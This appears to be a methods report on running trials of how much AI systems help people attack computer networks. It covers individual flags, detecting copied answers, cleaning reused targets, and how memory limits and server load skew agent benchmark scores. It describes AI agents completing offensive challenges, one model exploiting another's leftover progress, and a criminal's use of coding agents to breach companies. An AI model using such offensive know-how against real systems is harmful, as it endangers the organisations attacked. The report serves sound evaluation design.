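picoCTF's organisers used a similar method for most of their generated problems, hashing the instance number with a secret. Masaryk University's homework software has no secret key. As Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, explain, it hashes an identifier such as the student's email address and uses the result as a seed. It runs on students' own computers, so an advanced student could work out the answers from the code, although Vykopal and colleagues expect this to be harder than doing the homework. An AI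 system might make it easier, which would give the AI-assisted arm a shortcut unrelated to attacking networks. In a trial, staff should calculate the flags on their own server and send only the finished strings to the target.

### Inserting and checking the flags

A snapshot restores the same files for everyone, so staff have to insert the individual flags after each restore and before the participant connects. They save the snapshot with a placeholder for each flag, such as FLAG{not-set-2}. If the insertion fails unnoticed and a participant submits a placeholder, staff will know that the target was faulty. Once the machines have started, a script replaces the placeholders over a management connection. It also changes each file's date to match its neighbours, because a newer date would make the file stand out. Finally, it reads each flag back the way the participant will, for example by querying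 the database.

When participant 37 submits a flag for step 2, the scorer calculates the correct flag from her number and compares the two. If the two match, it records the time. If not, it compares her submission with all 650 flags, which takes a fraction of a second. She sees only that her answer was incorrect, but staff receive an alert if the flag belongs to someone else. Masaryk's staff used to look for cheating by querying a database manually, until Majdan set out to automate the work in *Cheating Detection in KYPO Cyber Range Platform*.

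Staff also need to test the scorer with every flag. A programming error in one picoCTF problem removed a final "t" or "d" from submissions, so the scorer rejected correct answers for about one instance in 13. The organisers had solved several instances beforehand without noticing the error. In a trial of 130 participants, such an error would affect about ten, and someone who tested five instances would have a 67 per cent chance of missing it. A script can submit all 650 flags before the first session.

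### What a copied answer proves

Vykopal and colleagues tested their software in a course with 207 students and found seven suspicious cases. In one, a student submitted a classmate's port number before he had started his own network. The two explained that he had borrowed the classmate's laptop, which was running the classmate's network. In another, a student submitted a classmate's port number 90 seconds before the classmate did, and claimed to have typed it at random.

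Short answers can also match by accident. The software chose ports from about 63,500 numbers, so a random guess had roughly a 1 in 330 chance of matching the port of one of the other 194 students who logged in. But it chose one password from only 700 numbers, so the chance of a match was about 1 in 4. A match on a 16-character flag is much stronger evidence of copying, though staff should still ask the participants for an explanation.

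Vykopal and colleagues also looked for students who finished implausibly fast. Three took 58 seconds on a task that needed at least 45 seconds of typing and waiting, not counting time to think. In an uplift trial, this check could wrongly flag AI-assisted participants, because the AI system may make them much faster.

Individual answers do not stop people from sharing a method. One student admitted that he and his roommate had shared the steps for a task but not the answer. A correct flag also does not prove that the participant used the intended method. Another student was supposed to capture a file's contents from network traffic, but opened the file on the server instead.

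### Which changes affect difficulty

Changing a secret is usually harmless if participants only have to copy it, but it can change the difficulty if they have to find, guess or decrypt it.

| What differs | Harmless if | Changes the difficulty if |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Everyone's has the same length and format | Some participants have to decode theirs |
| Port number | Everyone scans all ports | Only some of the ports are among the 1,000 that Nmap, a common scanning tool, checks by default |
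| Username | A document contains it | Participants have to guess it from a list |
| Password | A document contains it | Participants have to guess it, or some contain characters such as $ that have a special meaning on the command line |
| Encryption key | All keys take equal work to break | One key leaves the message readable |

The last row describes a case from picoCTF. In the ZOR problem, teams had to decrypt a message whose key was one of 256 values. One of the 100 instances had the key 0, which left the message unencrypted, so teams could simply copy the flag. Teams submitted about ten wrong answers for each right one on most instances, but more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones on this instance. Staff can prevent this by excluding such values and checking every generated instance.

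SecGen, a tool from Leeds Beckett University, varies much more than the flags. Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues (2017) report in *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* that it can randomly choose the vulnerabilities, services, ports and password strength, and can encode a flag before hiding it. Staff can limit the choice to vulnerabilities with a particular difficulty label, such as medium. But the label is the developers' judgement, and two medium vulnerabilities could differ greatly in difficulty if the participant's attack software includes a working exploit for only one of them.

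Schreuders and colleagues used SecGen in a competition for 59 students. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 14 rated the difficulty as about right. The survey does not show whether different SecGen networks with the same labels are equally hard, because its questions covered the event as a whole and the teams apparently all attacked the same three machines. Researchers can still use SecGen for a trial with a single target, because it makes all its random choices before it builds any machines. Staff can save one set of choices, review it and build the same network for everyone, changing only the flags.

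### Passwords that take equally long to guess

The time to guess a staff password depends on its position in the word list, as with the random passwords in rebuilt targets. At five guesses a second, position 100 takes 20 seconds and position 50,000 takes about 2 hours 47 minutes, over a third of an eight-hour session. In a one-hour session, participants could get no further than position 18,000, so those whose passwords came later could not succeed. If staff draw passwords at random from the first 50,000, the search takes 83 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 48 minutes. Random assignment would balance these delays between the arms on average, but the delays would still add a lot of noise.

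Staff can instead draw the passwords from a narrow band, such as positions 901 to 1,100. Every search then takes between 180 and 220 seconds, and each of the 130 participants can have a different password. The Masaryk homework similarly used a number between 1300 and 2000 as its guessable password, so at five guesses a second, reaching the highest number would take 140 seconds longer than reaching the lowest. Vykopal and colleagues excluded 1337, a number popular with hackers, because some students might try it first.

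The band works for only one list, because a password at position 1,000 in one list may be at position 60,000 in another, or missing. Staff should install a single list on the starting machine, or check each password's position in every list they provide. They should also choose passwords of the same type. If some include the company's name and others are ordinary words, a participant who thinks of trying the company's name, or whose AI system suggests it, will find only the first kind early.

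It is simpler to give everyone the same password and individual flags. But a participant who learns the password from a friend can skip the search and still capture her own flag, so the scorer won't detect the copying. With individual passwords, the friend's password fails, and staff can find the attempt if the login page records a keyed hash of each rejected password. The extra work is probably not worthwhile for a step that takes three minutes, but it makes more sense for a password that opens most of the network.

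### Whether a password's content steers participants

SRI, an American research institute, ran SaikoCTF, the hacking game that used the digits 4 and 9 as bait. The game had 327 participants from 59 countries across all events. The researchers expected people who had used a password containing one of these digits to favour a port or address with the same digit.

In the online games, Denker and colleagues found no significant effect of the digits, even on participants' first three targets, and suspected that on-screen position mattered more. SRI's *EkoParty Cover Sheet* (2025) describes the same challenges at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its analysis of the digits was unfinished, but when participants in other tasks chose from a grid of photographs, their early choices tended to be near the top left. Mather, Patterson and colleagues repeated the digit challenges with four people but did not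 analyse the results (*In-Person, Lab Cover Sheet*, 2025). These studies give little reason to avoid particular digits in passwords, but staff should list servers and ports in the same order for everyone.

Information about the attack itself had a much stronger effect. In another pair of SaikoCTF challenges, the treatment group received misleading evidence, such as an incomplete scan that pointed to one vulnerability and missed an easier route. Denker and colleagues report that the planted evidence made the odds of the expected biased behaviour 13 times higher, for example pursuing that vulnerability instead of repeating the scan. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), by Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, also found that planted information influenced which path participants at two conferences chose.

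The words in a password can give this kind of information. Payroll88 might lead a participant to try the payroll server, while Orchard88 would not. Individual passwords should therefore contain no words that suggest a machine or a job, unless everyone's password gives the same hint.

Outdated passwords can mislead participants too. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists an exercise with 22 red-team participants in which researchers planted realistic but potentially wrong information, including files with outdated credentials. Trial staff do the same by accident if they change a password but leave the old one in a file.

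### Finding old copies of a changed password

If staff give the database account a new password for each participant, they also have to update the copy in the database service's settings. The configuration file for the company's website and a nightly backup script may contain copies too. The document planted for the participant, the reference solution, and any scripts that imitate employees also need the new password.

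Staff should list all these places when they design the target and have one script update them from a single value. To find places missing from the list, they can save the snapshot with a distinctive temporary password, such as Zq7-Temporary-4418, and search every disk for it after the script has replaced it. A common word would also turn up in unrelated files.

A plain text search will miss some copies. Windows often stores text with two bytes per character, Word documents are compressed, and some scripts contain passwords encoded in a form such as Base64. The search tool therefore has to unpack documents and look for each of these forms. It still can't find passwords that Windows has encrypted or stored as hashes, so staff also have to test the logins.

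They should restart every service and run every scheduled task that uses the account, because a program that logged in before the change may keep working until its next restart. They should then log in with the new password and confirm that the old one fails. The acceptance test, which runs the reference solution on a separate copy, should use the next participant's own passwords so that it also detects faults that affect only her values.

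## What earlier users leave behind in a target

Individual flags make it harder for participants to share answers, but an earlier user can still accidentally help a later one by leaving something behind in the target, such as a stolen password or a working administrator account. When researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reused the challenges from a trial with human participants, they saw one AI model benefit from what another had left behind.

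### RAND's trial and retest

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, which Aguirre and colleagues ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest of the three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. But the estimates were generally not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain.

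RAND's summary of the trial does not describe how the organisers assigned targets to participants or reset them afterwards. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, which is some evidence that used targets did not often contain a shortcut to the end, since some participants would probably have found it. The results on the easiest chain provide no such evidence. If each arm had 40 novices, the 18-point difference on that chain would be about seven people, so shortcuts in a few targets could have changed it noticeably.

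Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. They used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with simple instructions and a little human help when a process hung. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. In at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

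Sperisen and colleagues call this a "piggy-back" attack and reasonably warn that AI agents could exploit company systems in the same way after an incomplete clean-up. When researchers want to measure each model separately, however, a piggy-back attack is a reset failure, because the second model's result depends on what the first one did.

Suppose the first model spends 50 minutes creating an administrator account and then gets stuck. The second model finds the account and captures the last flag in 15 minutes. The results would show one failure and one quick success, but on a clean target the second model might have needed an hour or also failed. Running the models in the opposite order might have reversed the ranking.

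The second model's time, cost and chance of finishing can all improve. A score that counts completed steps might fall instead, because the model can skip steps that are already done. The first model's score doesn't change, but any comparison or average that includes the second run may be wrong.

This problem probably doesn't change RAND's main conclusion. People had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges, while the agents needed less than an hour. Even if the model that inherited progress would have taken three times as long on a clean target, it would still have been much faster than the people. A comparison between Sonnet and Opus on that challenge would be much less reliable. Researchers can fix the comparison by running the second model again on a fresh target, which should cost only a few dollars.

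Researchers who want to study piggy-back attacks could plant the same abandoned account in a random half of the targets and measure how much it helps each model, instead of depending on whatever the previous run left.

### Meta's two-host range

Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a guide to running the company's test of AI agents, recommends using each pair of attacker and target only once, so both machines start every run in a known good state.

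The attacker is a Linux machine with a standard set of attack tools. The target is a Windows server with two planted user accounts. One, FrankFurter, has no special rights. Its password is too strong to guess, but the agent receives it in its instructions. The other, PaigeTurner, is an administrator with an easily guessed password. A shared folder that anyone can read contains a welcome message that mentions PaigeTurner and a private folder, which holds the file worth stealing. The two machines can reach only each other on their private network, but both can connect to the internet so that the agent can download tools and upload stolen files.

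Both accounts can write to both folders. An agent that received a used pair could therefore find anything the previous agent had saved there, such as a list of passwords or a working script. It might also find the previous agent's files on the attacker.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report 85 runs of this test with four AI models. Every run had its own pair of machines, isolated so that one run could not affect another. In each run they looked for actions such as creating accounts, scheduling tasks, clearing logs, turning off security software, locking out users and deleting backups, which show how much an attacker can change.

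Some of these changes would help the next agent and others would hinder it. A new administrator account gives it a way in, but if the previous agent has locked PaigeTurner's account, the next one can't use that easier route. Leftovers can also cause scoring errors. For example, leaving a ransom note is one of the listed actions, so if an agent lists the files on a used target and an old note appears, a careless judge might credit the agent with writing it. Wan and colleagues used AI models to judge the transcripts and acknowledge that an AI judge sometimes credited actions that had not succeeded.

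The models in the 2024 test failed every time they tried to run an exploit, so they would have left fairly little behind. Agents that can solve RAND's challenges will leave much more, which makes Meta's advice more important now than when the company ran the test.

Teams that use a new pair for each run may still build different pairs. The paper describes both accounts as having no special rights, while Meta's guide makes PaigeTurner an administrator. A team that followed the paper would give its agents a harder target in every run than a team that followed the guide.

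### Meta's study with human participants

Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, helped people attack a single machine. Their 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking one machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with the model as well.

The machines were Wifinetic and Antique, two easy Linux targets from Hack The Box, an online hacking practice service. A random half of the volunteers attacked Wifinetic without the model and then Antique with it. The other half had the machines swapped, so a difference in difficulty between them affected both conditions about equally. Practice affected the conditions unequally because the hour with the model always came second.

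The novices completed 39 phases of the attack with the model and 32 without it, while the experts completed 6 per cent fewer with it than without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the study's procedure is still a useful example.

Between sessions, staff shut down the targets for good and wiped the home directories on the attack machines. This would have removed most of a volunteer's files and command history. But if volunteers had administrator rights on those machines, they could have installed programs or edited system settings, and these changes would have remained.

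Each volunteer also kept the same attack machine for both hours. Commands and notes saved in the first hour were presumably still there in the second, so a volunteer could reuse a scan command instead of working it out again. This could help only in the second hour, when volunteers had the model, so it would make the model look more useful than it was.

Wan and colleagues do not say whether any volunteer in the second hour received a target that another had attacked in the first. Reusing a target would probably have mattered little on Wifinetic, where the intended attack is mainly finding or cracking passwords and logging in with them. On Antique, the last step is to change a setting in the printing service so that its error log displays a protected file. If nobody undoes the change, the next user may be able to read the file in the log without taking that step. Designers can reduce such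 problems by choosing attacks that mostly involve reading files and logging in, although an attack on a realistic company network will usually include some steps that change the network.

### Where leftover state can persist

Staff who concentrate on the target's own machines can miss several other places.

| Place | What an earlier user may leave | How staff can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The target's disks | Accounts, scheduled tasks, changed settings, logs of the attack | Revert or replace every host |
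| The target's memory | Running programs and open logins | Restart or replace every host |
| The starting machine | Scan results, command history, cracked passwords | Replace the whole machine |
| Shared storage | Uploaded tools and stolen files | Give each participant a separate folder |
| The scoring server | Steps already marked as complete | Create a new record for each participant |
| The AI system | Saved conversations and notes | Create a new account and working folder for each participant |

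Earlier users can leave more useful information on the starting machine than in the target. Password-cracking programs such as John the Ripper and hashcat keep a file of the passwords they have already cracked. If the next participant steals the same encrypted password, the program can return the cracked password immediately. Old scan results left on the machine are especially useful when every target has the same addresses, as in the GAMBiT experiments that IARPA describes.

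Traces that earlier users leave on the starting machine mostly help with the early steps, such as finding machines and choosing which one to attack. RAND's novices gained most from AI on these steps. An unassisted novice who finds an earlier participant's notes could get much of the same help, which would shrink the measured uplift.

Restoring the target doesn't clean shared storage outside it, such as a file server from which everyone downloads tools or a central server that collects logs. A participant could also upload files to a public website. In Meta's two-host range, both machines have internet access, so an agent could do this, and the files would remain after staff deleted the machines.

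Only the assisted arm can use saved AI conversations. Suppose 78 assisted participants take turns on ten chatbot accounts and nobody clears the history. Everyone except the first user of each account, 68 people in all, can read how earlier participants attacked the same network. Some chatbots also draw on earlier conversations automatically, so a participant might benefit without opening the history. The measured uplift would then include help from other participants.

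An old conversation with the AI can also save a participant time by showing which wording of a request worked. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The organisers should therefore give each assisted participant a new account and turn off any memory feature that carries information between conversations.

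AI agents that run on the starting machine can keep their records there instead of in an online account. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a criminal who copied the agents Claude Code and Codex onto someone else's server. The server's owner downloaded the criminal's working directory, and researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions from it, including his instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. In an uplift trial, such a folder would give the next participant a detailed account of an earlier attack. If the organisers use the same starting machines for both arms, an unassisted participant could read it too.

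### Why one arm may benefit more

Leftovers can bias the result even if they are equally common in both arms, because participants with AI assistance may find more of them. An AI system may suggest listing every account and scheduled task as a routine step, or read a long log that a person would skip. None of these studies measured how often assisted and unassisted people find leftovers, but RAND's retest shows that an AI agent can recognise and use them.

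Suppose one target in ten has an administrator account, left by an earlier user, that gives access to the last flag. Among participants who receive such a target, 80 per cent of the AI-assisted arm and 30 per cent of the unassisted arm find the account. If nobody could capture the flag without it, 8 per cent of the whole assisted arm and 3 per cent of the whole unassisted arm will capture the flag. The trial would show an uplift of 5 percentage points on this step, even though the AI system only helped people find the leftover account.

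On an easier step, the account can instead slightly reduce the measured uplift. Suppose 75 per cent of assisted participants and 10 per cent of unassisted ones would capture the flag on a clean target, and that within each arm those who would fail are as likely as the others to find the account. The account then adds 2 points in the assisted arm, where only a quarter of participants need it, and 2.7 points in the unassisted arm. The measured uplift falls from 65 points to 64.3.

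An arm whose participants search more thoroughly therefore gains most from leftovers on steps that are too hard for nearly everyone. A few successes on those steps can also have a large effect on the conclusion. In a trial with 78 people per arm, the 5-point uplift would come from about six successes in one arm and two in the other. The organisers should examine the recordings of all eight to see which account each participant used.

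Thorough searching can also waste time. An assisted participant might spend an hour investigating a broken script from an earlier session, while an unassisted participant never notices it. Researchers therefore can't correct for leftovers by assuming that they always help.

### Replacing targets or reverting them

After each session, staff can revert a target to its snapshots, or delete it and give the next participant a new clone. Both methods remove an earlier user's changes if they work, but a failed revert is harder to notice than a failed clone. If the revert command fails on the file server, the server may restart with the previous participant's files and accounts still on it. It would work normally, and the reference solution would still succeed on it. In a trial with 130 sessions and five hosts, staff make about 650 reverts. If one in 200 fails unnoticed, participants will receive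 about three hosts that still contain an earlier participant's changes.

If staff fail to create a new file server, the service checks will detect that it is missing before the participant logs in. If they fail to delete the old target, it takes up storage but doesn't affect the next participant, as long as she connects to the new one. Replacement also avoids a common problem with reverting, where someone adds a disk later and leaves it out of the snapshot.

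Replacement has its own weaknesses. If staff test the attack on the original image and forget to clean it, every clone will contain whatever they left behind. Replacement also deletes evidence that researchers may need if a result looks suspicious. To preserve that evidence, staff can disconnect each used target, shut it down and keep its disks until the analysis is finished. If the targets are linked clones, the saved disks take up little space.

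Where cloning is automatic, giving each participant a new target and a new starting machine takes little extra work, so a trial should normally do so. Reverting is still useful within a session. If a participant breaks her network beyond repair, staff can return it to its starting state without exposing her to anything other participants left behind, although she will lose her changes.

Before the trial, staff can test the whole reset process by acting as a careless participant. They leave a distinctively named file, account or message in every place listed in the table, carry out the normal reset, then log in as the next participant and search for each item. If the conversation with the AI system is still there, for example, the reset missed the account that holds it.

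If a participant submits someone else's flag during the trial, an earlier user may have left it on her target, so staff should inspect the target before the next session. But if she uses a leftover administrator account to capture her own flags, the scorer will accept them. Staff therefore also need to compare the accounts and scheduled tasks on each target with an approved list before giving it to a participant.

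## Unequal computing resources in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment

Two clean targets with identical files can still behave differently if one has less memory or shares its physical server with heavier workloads. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how much a difference in computing resources changed an AI agent's test scores.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task consists of an instruction, a container to work in and a script that tests the result. The benchmark also lists recommended processor capacity and memory for each task.

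### How a memory limit ends a run

Software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each one and kills the container if its memory use reaches a hard limit. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended figure, so a container with 2 GB reserved would be killed if it briefly needed slightly more. Up to 6 per cent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also differed from those on the official leaderboard, which uses a provider that lets containers briefly exceed their allocation.

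Such brief excesses are common. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use once a second while the agent Claude Code worked on software tasks. The agent program itself needed about 185 MB. The tools it started, such as test suites, raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. A 2 GB limit would have killed that run, even though its average use was about an eighth of the limit.

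### What happened when Anthropic relaxed the limits

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with six resource configurations, keeping the model, the agent software and the tasks the same. The table shows three of them.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
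| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resource limits to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly removed false failures. Fewer containers crashed during short peaks in resource use, but the success rate hardly changed. Anthropic argues that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. The averages don't show whether this is right. Errors fell by 3.7 points and successes rose by about 2, so more than half of the runs that no longer crashed may have succeeded, but the rise is small enough to be chance.

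Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so agents must also have been solving tasks they would otherwise have failed without crashing. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing large data-science packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the calculation themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. Higher memory limits make the task easier for models that install the large packages, so the benchmark no longer measures quite the same ability.

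Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though its size varied. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need fewer resources, Anthropic changed only the amount of memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory, across 227 problems attempted ten times each.

Researchers at Amazon also found that resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 commercial models with and without the benchmark's memory and time limits. The researchers reported a typical gain of 5 to 10 points without the limits, but Claude Sonnet 4.0 gained less than one point and GPT-5.2 almost 12. Because they removed both limits together, they couldn't measure how much of the gain came from memory. Most of it came from a few tasks that kept running out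 of time.

The uneven gains matter more for an uplift trial than the average gain. The same limits reduced some models' performance more than others'. A limit that applies to both arms of a trial could likewise hold back one arm more than the other.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers three times the recommended amount a reasonable hard limit.

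Terminal-Bench's developers used this approach for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose settings for time, processors and memory that did not affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most capable models rarely or never reach. The developers report fewer time-outs and errors than in version 3.0, but the new settings may not be the only cause, because the developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

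They treat a change in the agent's resources as a new major version, so everyone has to rerun the tests. In an uplift trial, changing the memory or moving to different servers likewise starts a new batch.

However, "within noise" is a weak standard because a small calibration test can miss a large effect. If staff run each setting only twice, almost any two settings will pass. As with variants, staff need to rule out any difference larger than they would accept.

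### Variation that remains on the same hardware

Agents' scores also vary even when the computing resources stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two agent programs and two randomness settings. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

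The six-point gap in Bjarnason and colleagues' study is the largest between repeated runs of one configuration, and averaging more runs reduces its influence. The six-point gap in Anthropic's experiment is instead a difference between the averages of two configurations. More runs would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove it.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so chance affects its scores more than it would on a larger benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks. With the same randomness per task, the standard deviation for 89 tasks would be about 3.6 points, and two runs on identical machines would differ by at least six points almost a quarter of the time. Someone comparing one run on a small server with one on a large server could therefore easily mistake chance for a hardware effect.

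The variation persisted when Bjarnason and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next word every time. Rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

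Some of the remaining variation may not come from the model. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports that three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.679. The paper rules out the environment as a cause because each run started from an identical state, but a server can still be busier during one run than another.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested more directly how much of the variation between runs comes from retraining the finished program. Agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored each resulting program between 0 and 1. Scores from repeated runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.011. Retraining some of the finished programs changed their scores by only about 0.0002. Almost all the variation therefore arose while the agents were working,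 although changes in the online service that supplied the model could have contributed.

### Three completed attacks in ten

Results vary even more visibly in attacks on a multi-host network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes repeated runs on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and nobody was defending the network.

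With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten. If both versions were equally capable, a gap of at least three completions would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also finished a second range that no model had finished before, which is better evidence of improvement.

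AISI does not report how much of the variation came from the machines. Researchers could measure this by running the same model many times on two servers, alternating between them. AI agents are better suited than people to testing a trial's servers before the participants arrive, because people would remember the target from earlier runs.

### What applies to human participants

Anthropic's six-point difference doesn't show how much extra memory would help human attackers. The agents worked on coding tasks, and a killed container usually ended their attempt. A person whose scan stops can restart it, so the same fault might make them lose ten minutes of an eight-hour session.

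The mechanism also applies to people, because attack tools need memory and processors no matter who starts them. Suppose each participant's starting machine has 4 GB of memory, the desktop uses 1.5 GB, and each scan needs 250 MB. An unassisted participant runs two scans at once, which brings the total to 2 GB. An assisted participant runs a script from the AI system that starts 12 scans at once, which brings the total to 4.5 GB. Her machine then has to kill a process or move data from memory to the much slower disk. Both participants have the same limit, but only the assisted one reaches it, so the measured uplift shrinks.

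Participants who are allowed to use AI agents could reach the limit sooner. *MemMux* (2026) describes a test of software for managing such agents, in which 12 simulated agents each held about 1.5 GB of memory. Together they needed about 18 GB, but the machine had just over 15 GB. None of these experiments had human participants, so they don't show how often either arm of a trial would run out of memory.

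The appropriate limit on computing resources depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. A tight limit understates how much the AI system would help an attacker who could rent a larger machine for a few dollars, while a very generous one overstates how much it would help an attacker with only an old laptop. For most trials, it seems best to make the starting machine large enough that participants in both arms rarely reach its limits, and to report its size.

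### Contention between neighbouring targets

Other people's work can also slow a participant down. A heavy scan of one target can take processor time, disk access or network capacity from other targets on the same physical server. Gupta and colleagues found that running several tasks on one machine divided its bandwidth and slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed.

A server running many sessions may run out of memory before it runs out of processor capacity. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 GB of memory could hold 32 to 64 of their agents if it reserved enough for each one's peak use. The agents would then use less than 36 per cent of its processor capacity. Staff who look only at processor use might therefore put too many sessions on a server. The figures will differ for Windows networks, so staff need to measure their own.

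Contention can bias the result in either direction, depending on how the organisers assign participants to servers. Suppose four participants share each server, and each assisted participant slows each of the other three by six minutes. If the arms use separate servers, assisted participants lose 18 minutes and unassisted participants lose none. If each server has two participants from each arm, assisted participants lose six minutes because they share with one other assisted participant, while unassisted participants lose 12 because they share with two. Mixing the arms reduces the bias from 18 minutes against the AI system to six minutes in its favour. Reserving enough resources for every target would remove most of the bias.

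### What to log and equalise

| Resource | What to log | How to equalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Use on each machine, and time spent waiting for the physical processor | Reserve the same number of cores on the same processor model |
| Memory | Peak use, memory moved to disk and killed processes | Reserve each machine's full amount and don't promise it to another |
| Disk | Free space and the time each read or write takes | Use the same type of disk and limit how much of its speed one target can take |
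| Network delay | Round-trip time, lost packets and download speed | Give every target the same bandwidth and the same route to its starting machine |
| Neighbouring targets | Which sessions shared a server, and the server's total load | Run the same number of targets on each server, with both arms on every server |

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka set a good example for assigning sessions to servers. In their two larger studies, every machine ran every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not affect only one combination. Trial organisers can likewise run sessions from both arms on every server.

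Staff should log the resources each machine used as well as those assigned to it. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), every container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GB, but the system did not enforce it and some containers used more. Staff should also record the highest value as well as the average, because an average can hide short peaks. If a machine normally uses 230 MB and jumps to 4,060 MB for two seconds, its average for that minute is only about 360 MB.

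A process can also come close to a limit without being killed. *SkillEffect* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the system killed no processes for lack of memory and moved no memory to disk, and it records other signs of memory pressure separately. Staff can use the same distinction to find sessions that were slow but did not obviously crash.

The assisted arm also depends on the AI company's servers. Anthropic noticed that agents' success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but did not measure this formally. The organisers should log response times and every failed request, and spread assisted sessions over different hours. Otherwise, a week of slow responses could make the AI system seem less useful than it is.

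The organisers should decide before the trial what to do with sessions that reach a limit. Gupta and colleagues counted infrastructure failures as failures instead of removing them from the total. A trial should likewise keep these sessions in its main analysis and report how many there were in each arm. Dropping every session with a killed process may remove mainly the assisted participants who ran the most tools.

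## How much differences between targets cost a trial

An imaginary trial with 78 AI-assisted and 79 unassisted participants, the same total as RAND recruited, can show how much differences between targets might reduce a trial's precision or bias its result. Its times, success rates and fault rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real range.

### Differences in completion time

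Suppose the trial measures how long each participant takes to reach the last flag. Times vary because people differ in skill and luck, and because some targets are slower or harder than others. If every participant gets a separate target and neither source of variation affects the other, their variances add up. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) The number of participants needed for a given precision is proportional to the total, so differences between targets multiply it by:

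1 + (target variance / person variance)

Researchers usually take the logarithm of completion times first, because a few people take much longer than everyone else. If the standard deviation on this scale is 0.8 between people and 0.2 between targets, a person one standard deviation slower than average takes 2.2 times as long, while a target one standard deviation slower adds 22 per cent. The variances are then 0.64 and 0.04, so a trial with different targets needs 6.25 per cent more participants than one with a single target, or about ten more people.

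If the standard deviation between targets were 0.4 instead, the trial would need 25 per cent more, or 39 people. Staff should therefore remove large random differences between targets first. Once targets differ much less than people do, recruiting ten more volunteers may be cheaper than months of further work on the range.

The calculation requires a completion time for everyone, but in RAND's trial most people never finished the harder chains. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI access, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the standard deviations above, about 18 finishers in each arm would usually be enough to detect that difference, so the trial probably had too few finishers. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and people who finish with an AI system may be less skilled than those who finish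 without one.

### Success or failure

The organisers can instead count how many people capture the last flag. With this outcome, random differences between individual targets don't make the estimate less precise.

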